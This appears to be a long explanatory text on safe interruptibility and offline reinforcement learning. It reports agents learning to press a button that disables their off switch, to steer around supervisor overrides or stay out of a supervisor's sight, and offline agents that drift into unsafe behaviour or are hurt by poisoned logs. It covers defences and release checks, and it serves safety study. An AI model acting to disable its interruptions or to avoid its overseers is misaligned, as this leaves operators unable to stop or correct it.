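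Without interruptions, an agent that always takes a earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose that an interruption occurs in state 2 with probability θ. The agent earns 1 on the first step, 1 − θ on average on the second and at most 1 on each step after that, so its policy is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5θ

With θ = 0.5 this is 1.75, and the true value is lower because later interruptions also reduce the reward. An agent that always takes b in state 1 gets a reward of 0.9 per step, for a value of 1.8, and never enters the state where interruptions happen.

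Sarsa learns to take b. If the interruptions then stopped, its policy would still be worth 1.8 when 2 was available, so it fails the definition. Q-learning values a in state 1 at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and b at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, however often people interrupt. It does not learn to work around its operators, so it keeps entering state 2 and earns less than Sarsa while the interruptions last.

### The off switch and the whisky

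In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built small test environments for problems of this kind. An agent moves around a grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch environment, the route to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. An interrupted episode earns −100 and an uninterrupted one less than 50, so this route averages below −25. The agent can also take a slightly longer route over a button that disables the interruptions. A reward-maximising agent should press the button, but the designers want one that doesn't.

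In the whisky environment, the agent can get 5 extra points by drinking a flask of whisky on its way to the goal. After drinking it, the agent acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to arrive. The designers want the agent to take its future behaviour into account and walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and A2C, an on-policy method, both with small neural networks. They ran each agent 20 times for a million steps and dropped the worst quarter, leaving 15 runs, which probably makes the results look steadier than they were. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. In the whisky environment, Rainbow drank, while a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update avoided the whisky. Q-learning's target values the state after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal, so drinking appears to add 5 points with no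 drawback.

Rainbow ignored the off switch only after a change to the program made it learn from the executed action (up, into the wall) instead of the action it had proposed (left, towards the goal). Leike and colleagues also limited Rainbow to one-step targets, because with three-step targets it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Uncorrected multi-step returns include the effects of moves the agent makes while drunk, so the target again depends on the behaviour policy.

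### What decides is the objective

Leike and colleagues attributed the results to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this difference does not predict how a method responds to overrides.

Langlois and Everitt define a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which adds a function P_A(a|π,s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can describe an emergency button, a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act. Q-learning's objective, the Bellman optimality equation, does not contain P_A, so its solution is the same with and without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that tabular Q-learning converges to this solution as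 long as every action keeps being *executed* in every state. Epsilon-greedy exploration cannot ensure this by itself, since overrides may block the random actions.

Sarsa extends to this setting in two ways. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that the environment executes, while *virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt tested both, along with tabular Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and keeps those that collect the most reward.

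| Method | What it estimates or maximises | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best value if the agent's choices are always executed | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Value of the agent's policy if its choices are always executed | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Value of what the agent will really do, overrides included | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reward actually collected | Yes | No |

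Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning. What it shares with Q-learning is an objective that leaves out the overrides.

The number of runs per method is uncertain, because the figures in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* list 15 while the appendix lists 10. The appendix also reports the same final behaviour in all runs. However, individual virtual Sarsa runs on the off-switch task switched between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. They also shrank the whisky grid and biased the drunken moves away from the goal, so that drinking would hurt performance enough to matter.

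None of the four methods behaves as the designers want in both environments, because each either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them. A designer can still get both results from Q-learning by recording the two kinds of change differently in the data. If the program records the action the drunken agent selected instead of the random move that replaced it, the random moves become part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask.

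### Executed and intended actions in a log

The same choice arises when learning from a log in which people sometimes took over. Suppose a supervisor makes the delivery robot turn back on 60% of its drives through the long corridor. Driving forward there earns a reward of 6, turning back earns −1, and γ is 0.9. The short corridor is still worth 3.6 from the lobby, and nobody interrupts the robot there.

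| Action in the log for an overridden drive | Value of driving forward in the long corridor | Value of choosing the long corridor | Choice in the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed: turn back | 6 | 5.4 | Long corridor |
| Intended: drive forward | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−1 + 0.9 × 3.6) = 3.74 | 3.37 | Short corridor |

When the log records the intended action, driving forward seems to fail 60% of the time for no visible reason, and the robot learns to go where the supervisor does not intervene. The update rule is the same in both rows.

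Whether to record the intended or the executed action depends on whether the learned policy should account for what changed the action. Wheel slips continue after training, so the intended action is the one to record, as in the cliff-walking example. When a supervisor changes the action, the executed action is the one to record if the supervisor will later leave or if the robot should not learn to avoid them.

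Automatic safety filters, which replace dangerous actions before they reach the motors, raise the same question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the value network on the executed action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes two options for off-policy methods. The learner can store the filter's safe action as if an expert had chosen it, or store its own proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. An agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it, which is harmless if the filter stays in place.

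Some designers want the agent to learn about the safety check. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues' *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that training to balance a pendulum and stabilise a small drone went better when the agent lost reward each time the check intervened. This teaches the agent to avoid triggering the check, which is sensible if the check is a fixed rule about dangerous actions. If the check is a human supervisor, though, the agent might avoid interventions by staying out of the supervisor's sight.

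Recording the executed action does not help if the supervisor reacts to something the log omits, as the person at the glass door did. A supervisor might turn the robot back only when someone is standing in the long corridor. If the recorded state does not show that person, Q-learning still values driving forward at 6, and without the supervisor the robot would run into people. If the state does show the person but the supervisor stepped in every time, the log has no example of driving on, so its estimated value is a guess.

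### Where the guarantee stops

The theorems apply to values stored in a table. With shared weights, as in the example where both corridors use one weight, the estimates also depend on how often each action appears in the data. Overrides change these proportions, even if the log records every executed action correctly. The Rainbow result shows that a small network can still ignore an off switch, but it comes from 15 selected runs on one task.

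Safe interruptibility is harder to guarantee for agents that plan. An agent that predicts interruptions and maximises the reward it will actually collect chooses the policy worth 1.8 in the two-state example, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that such a policy is not safely interruptible in general. They prove a weaker guarantee for an idealised planner that treats interruptions as changes to its own policy, but no computer could run this planner. They leave open whether methods that search directly for good policies can easily be made safely interruptible, and the evolution strategy's behaviour at the off switch is some evidence that they can't.

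Several learners together can also lose the property. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes by hand, except when the car behind is too close, so the car behind can learn to tailgate in order to drive faster. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each other's interruptions affect Q-learners that see only their own actions. The problem disappears if every learner sees all the actions, or if a signal marks each step at which someone was interrupted and the learners discard those steps. Discarding steps is safe under their model of interruptions, but in general it can make a state seem unreachable by removing every record of reaching it.

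Ignoring interruptions also falls short of cooperating with them. MIRI describes safe interruptibility as one piece of *corrigibility*, which means that an agent helps its operators correct or replace it. A Q-learner does not take a detour to disable the off switch, but it would step on the button that does so if that were the shortest route to the goal. It also would not finish its work early to prepare for a shutdown at two o'clock every night. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

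### Later work

Researchers now use the off-switch grid to test language-model agents, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). In the second paper, the agent reads a description of the grid and its mechanics that doesn't mention safety. The Q-learning theorem doesn't cover an agent that can work out from text what a button does.

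*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further than indifference, recommending that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with these controls. It recommends building them outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. They do not rely on what the agent has learned, although an agent could still learn to avoid the situations in which people use them.

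Overrides can also cause trouble after they end. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly to a destination through other air traffic. Its network has a memory, which keeps updating during an override from manoeuvres the network did not choose. They compared flights with and without an override, using the same starting conditions and random seed, and found that the overridden flights had a higher risk of collision after the drone regained control.

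The drone learned with PPO, an on-policy method. During training, Conrad and colleagues gave the policy no credit or blame for proposals that an override had replaced, but the drone's performance still suffered after overrides. Their best design also gave the network its last proposal and an indicator of whether an override had replaced it, and processed these inputs separately from the sensor data. With this design, the drone had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than with the standard network with memory, and did no worse on flights without interruptions.

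## Safety of policies learned from recorded behaviour

A program that learns from records takes no actions while it trains, so it can learn from past accidents without causing new ones. The risk comes later, when an untested policy begins to act. The log may contain little information about what could go wrong.

### What a recorded crash can teach

Suppose a driving log covers 100 approaches to a pedestrian crossing hidden behind parked vans. Drivers slowed down 60 times, for a reward of 9 each time. They kept their speed 40 times. In 39 of those cases they saved time, for a reward of 10, and in the other they crashed, for a reward of −1,000. Each record ends at the crossing, so Q-learning estimates the value of slowing down as 9 and of keeping speed as (39 × 10 − 1,000)/40 = −15.25, and its greedy policy always slows down.

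Behaviour cloning copies how often the drivers chose each action, so the clone keeps its speed on 40% of approaches. If the true crash rate when keeping speed is one in 40, the clone crashes on 1% of all approaches, the same rate as the drivers. Deleting the crash from the log would barely help, because the clone would still copy the 39 drivers who kept their speed and got through by luck.

Bootstrapping uses the estimated value of later actions to update the values of earlier ones. Suppose the 40 fast drivers had taken the last bend at a speed that left no time to slow down. With γ = 0.9, the target for taking the bend that fast is 0.9 × (−15.25) = −13.7, even in the records of drivers who had no accident.

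All of this depends on the reward. If the logged reward is based only on travel time and is 0 for a crash, keeping speed has an average reward of 9.75 and the greedy policy always chooses it. That policy would crash on 2.5% of approaches, more often than the drivers or the policy cloned from them.

### Routes that nobody took

An offline learner can join parts of different trajectories, as the delivery robot did with the lift and the side door. Parts that were safe separately may be dangerous together. Suppose one driver descends a long hill fast, braking all the way, and stops well before the junction. Another descends slowly and brakes late. Neither has an accident. If the log omits brake temperature, Q-learning can combine the fast descent with the late braking, and the hot brakes may not stop the vehicle in time.

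In simulation, policies learned from entirely safe records often behave unsafely. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 simulated robot tasks and trained several methods on the rest. They called a policy safe if it averaged at most 10 unsafe steps per episode. Cloning averaged 44. FISOR, a method designed to avoid violations, collected more reward than cloning but averaged 107 unsafe steps. The averages do not separate the effect of joining trajectories from that of extrapolating to unrecorded actions, but in both cases the policy departs from the behaviour that made the records safe.

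### Dangers missing from the log

Careful operators make this problem worse because they stop a robot when it is about to hit an obstacle, which ends the recording. The last recorded state is still safe, but if the operator hadn't stepped in, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Xue and colleagues call such states "safe-yet-infeasible". The log therefore shows robots driving towards obstacles many times but never colliding with one.

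FISOR shows how this misleads a learner. It estimates a hazard value Q_h with an update that resembles Q-learning's:

target = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), minₐ′ Q_h(s′,a′) )

Here h(s) is positive if state s is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The minimum selects the least dangerous next action, and the outer maximum tracks the worst moment ahead instead of adding up rewards. If a collision has h = 25 and γ is 0.99, a safe state that leads straight into a collision gets a value of 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 = 24.74. But in a log without violations, h is −1 everywhere, so the hazard values also settle at −1, and the state just before a collision gets the same value as one where the robot is standing still.

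Cloning and five existing safety methods, including FISOR, each met the cost limit in zero to three of the 17 tasks. Xue and colleagues then used a language model to turn a written description of the hazard into a cost function, with a margin that also marks nearby states as unsafe. A learned model of the environment continued the recorded trajectories to generate imaginary violations. With these additions, three of the methods met the limit in 8, 12 and 15 tasks. FISOR had the best result, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns in the data. The approach also used 100 real unsafe records per task to check the cost function, and it can cover only hazards that someone has described.

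A danger can be missing from a log even if nobody tried to avoid it. If keeping speed at the crossing causes a crash one time in 40, a log of 40 such approaches has a 36% chance of containing no crash.

Pessimism steers the policy away from actions that are rare or absent in the log, such as mounting the pavement, whether or not they are dangerous. It fails when a dangerous action is common in the log and has always turned out well there. With 40 crash-free records of keeping speed and the earlier penalty of 2.5/√n, keeping speed scores 10 − 0.40 = 9.60 and slowing down scores 9 − 0.32 = 8.68, so the learner keeps its speed. A penalty large enough to allow for a crash, such as 1,000/√n, would make the learner slow down, but only because the log has more records of slowing down.

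The policy learned from interrupted recordings depends heavily on how the program treats the interruption. Suppose each step has a reward of -1 and the program treats a supervisor's intervention as the normal end of an episode, with a value of 0 from then on. Driving at an obstacle then looks like a quick way to end the episode. A program that assigns a very low value to what follows an intervention will avoid the obstacle.

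### Training with the wrong rewards

Offline methods can be so pessimistic about what the data doesn't cover that the rewards hardly matter. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in 15 D4RL datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods on these data and on 15 robot-arm tasks, and scored the policies by the true reward.

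The table shows some of the paper's results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic method. ATAC judges each policy by a low estimate of its value that is still roughly consistent with the data. As before, a score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

| Data | Cloning | ATAC, true reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
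| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC did better with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one, and far better than cloning. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are those in which it stayed upright and kept hopping. A pessimistic learner such as ATAC favours actions that keep it within the data for a long time, which in Hopper means not falling, even when the reward is wrong. Li and colleagues call this preference a "survival instinct".

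Pessimism about states outside the data keeps the robot hopping only if it is strong enough. Suppose negated rewards make every step worth −1, and γ is 0.9. Hopping forever is then worth −10. Falling over takes the robot out of the data after three steps, which together are worth −2.71. If the learner values states outside the data at −20, falling over is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × (−20) = −17.29, so the robot keeps hopping. If it values them at only −5, falling over is worth −6.36, so the robot falls over as soon as it can.

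Li and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic learner in effect maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within the data. If the policies that do this best also score well by the true reward, the learned policy is close to optimal even if the recorded reward is wrong.

The half-cheetah datasets show what happens when this condition fails. This robot's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a long episode is not evidence of good behaviour. The medium-expert data contain both mediocre and expert running, so a policy can stay within the data by running either way, and with wrong rewards ATAC scored well below cloning on these data. On expert data, staying within the data means running like the expert, so the reward hardly matters. The method also matters. On the medium data for a walking robot, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to between 1.2 and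 14.5 with the wrong ones.

Li and colleagues had two advantages in these experiments that a user with a faulty reward would lack. For each dataset and reward, they tried up to four settings of every method but one and chose the best by measuring true performance in the simulator. They also removed the recorded falls from the Hopper data in the wrong-reward runs, so that falling counted as leaving the data. Removing the falls explains little of ATAC's result, because with the true reward ATAC scored 88.1 without them and 84.8 with them.

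They conclude that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them, but this overstates how safe current methods are. In their test on 16 tasks with the unsafe records removed, ATAC met the cost limit of about 34 per episode in nine tasks, and PSPI, a similar method, met it in six. None of these 32 results would meet the limit of 10 that Xue and colleagues used.

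### When careful data hide a faulty reward

Pessimism protects users when the reward fails to penalise a harmful action that the operators in the log avoided anyway. If a designer forgets to penalise driving on the pavement, but no driver in the log ever drove there, a pessimistic policy will probably stay on the road.

The same effect can hide the mistake, because the policy performs well in tests and the designer concludes that the reward is right. The fault may appear only when someone adds more varied data or lets the policy explore. In the Hopper experiments, the varied medium-replay data contained more ways to stay upright, and the wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points. Li and colleagues also warn that correcting the reward may not remove a harmful habit in the data, such as a social bias, if the data contain too few alternatives.

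A useful control is to train a second policy with every reward set to zero. If it does about as well as the policy trained with the original rewards, that policy's success is weak evidence about the quality of those rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses this control to test rewards learned from human preferences, because the reward has little effect on what offline methods learn from purely expert data.

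Wrong rewards can harm offline learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) studies crossings where pedestrians step out from behind an obstruction. False reward labels of zero disturbed the training of IQL and CQL much more than that of BPPO, another offline method. The paper's explanation is that IQL and CQL bootstrap, so errors from these labels can build up over time.

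### Tampered records

Records can be deliberately corrupted, as well as incomplete or badly labelled. Developers often train on datasets that other people share, and *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a data provider who secretly alters a small part of one so that policies trained on it perform badly. The attacker in its threat model needs no expertise in robotics or driving. Pessimism is an unreliable defence because it uses the same records to determine which actions are well supported.

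In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) developed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They train 50 policies, adding random noise during training to limit how much any small group of records can change each policy. From the results, they calculate how much an attacker could reduce performance by altering a given number of records.

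For the Atari game Freeway, the method guarantees that performance drops by less than half even if an attacker alters 7.17% of the recorded games, or about 70 of 976. For Breakout the figure is 2.05%. An earlier method could guarantee this for only about 0.008% in either game. The method's noise lowers performance on clean data. In Freeway, DQN's average score fell from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, and in Breakout it fell from 385 to 268 at the highest noise level.

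A guarantee about average reward does not rule out a dangerous action in one rare situation. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculate, for each state, how many recorded games an attacker would have to alter to change the chosen action. At the middle noise level, DQN's average was 59 games in Freeway but only 8 in Breakout, so an attacker might change some decisions by altering very few games.

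### Learning under a cost limit

Designers can keep accidents separate from the reward by giving each step a cost, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of policy π and C(π) its expected total cost. The usual offline problem, which Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) state in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, is to

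maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ κ and D(π, b) ≤ ε

Here κ (kappa) is the cost limit, D measures how far π departs from the behaviour policy b, and ε is the largest departure allowed. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets κ = 0, the strictest cost limit.

Suppose a crash at the crossing counts as 1 toward the limit κ, and the reward depends only on time, with 10 for keeping speed and 9 for slowing down. If κ = 0.01, a policy may keep its speed on 40% of approaches, because 0.4 × 1/40 = 0.01. The limit applies to the average, so a policy that meets it can still crash.

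A common solution is to learn one value function for reward and another for cost, then choose the action with the highest Q_reward − λ × Q_cost. The program raises the weight λ while the estimated cost exceeds the limit. In this example, keeping speed is worth 10 − 0.025λ, so slowing down becomes the better choice once λ passes 40. If the log contains no crash, the estimated cost is zero and no value of λ changes the decision.

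Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* why learned policies often exceed the cost limit. An error in the reward estimate only lowers performance, but an error in the cost estimate can push a policy over the limit, especially one whose cost is already close to it. Choosing actions by reward minus estimated cost also favours actions whose cost the learner underestimates, much as the maximum in Q-learning favours overestimated values. The size of this effect varies, and in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) a less accurate cost estimate led to only slightly more violations.

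Su and colleagues' method discards every recorded trajectory that exceeds the limit. It then relabels the remaining ones as if each had started with the same cost budget, so that the policy also learns from trajectories well below the limit. In a simplified driving task with a maximum speed of 10, a policy trained only on driving at exactly that speed kept exceeding it, while a policy trained with the new method stayed below it by a margin.

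Most of these methods are tested on DSRL, a collection of simulated tasks introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Su and colleagues' method met the limit in 35 of 38 tasks. Keswani and colleagues report that theirs, FOCAL, met it in every task they tested. FOCAL uses hazard values like FISOR's. It seeks more reward where these values indicate that the policy can avoid all future violations, and tries to reduce violations elsewhere, while staying close to the recorded actions in both cases.

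"Safe" has a narrow meaning in these results. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a policy as safe if its average cumulative cost per episode is no more than a limit, κ. Even under that paper's strict limit of 5, a policy with nine zero-cost episodes and one with a cost of 50 would pass, because its average is 5. The benchmark data also include many violations to learn from. Logs from cautious operators may contain few, so the low success rates that Xue and colleagues found without such examples are a better guide to those logs.

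### Moving to live use

Many developers train a policy offline and then let it continue learning in use. Liang and colleagues note that performance usually drops catastrophically when this fine-tuning begins, because the new data differ from the old. This drop happens on the live system, so it could cause accidents even if the offline training caused none.

Choi and Xu describe two ways in which faulty value estimates contribute to a policy getting worse when it starts learning from live trials. If the learner overrates an untried action, it may change its policy for the worse before it has enough new data to correct the estimate. Excessively pessimistic estimates, such as CQL's, can also make the policy worse. Suppose an offline method values the best recorded action at 2 when it is worth 5, and an untried action at −20 when it is worth 3. Live trials soon raise the untried action's estimate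 to 3, so the greedy policy switches to it and earns 2 less per decision until further trials of the better action correct its estimate too.

Dropping pessimism as soon as the policy goes live can make it fail. Choi and Xu trained policies in simulated mazes with CQL, Cal-QL and RankQ, then fine-tuned them with either the same method or SAC, a standard online algorithm. In the large mazes, policies from all three methods reached the goal at least some of the time when fine-tuned with the same method, but failed when fine-tuned with SAC.

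Fine-tuning can also expose faults in the reward that were not apparent from the data. Once the robot explores, it collects records of behaviour that the original operators avoided, and only the reward determines whether it repeats that behaviour. A more cautious approach is to keep the policy fixed while it collects new records, retrain it offline, and test each new version before release.

### Checks before release

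Off-policy evaluation is weak for long tasks, so a good estimated value should not be enough for release. Developers can count how many records support each action the policy recommends. They can also train a second policy on the same log with every reward set to zero, then look at the states in which the two policies choose differently. If the policies almost never differ, the original policy is following the operators' habits and not the reward. Neither check can reveal a danger that is absent from the log, so developers should also ask the people who collected the data where they intervened and what they avoided.

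Trials can reveal such dangers, first in simulation and then with a supervisor ready to take over, but rare failures take many trials to find. Choi and Xu ran 288 trials with a real robot stacking cubes, a large number for this kind of research. A policy that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of completing them all without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Those trials should include the situations in which operators used to step in, since the log doesn't show what happens when nobody does.
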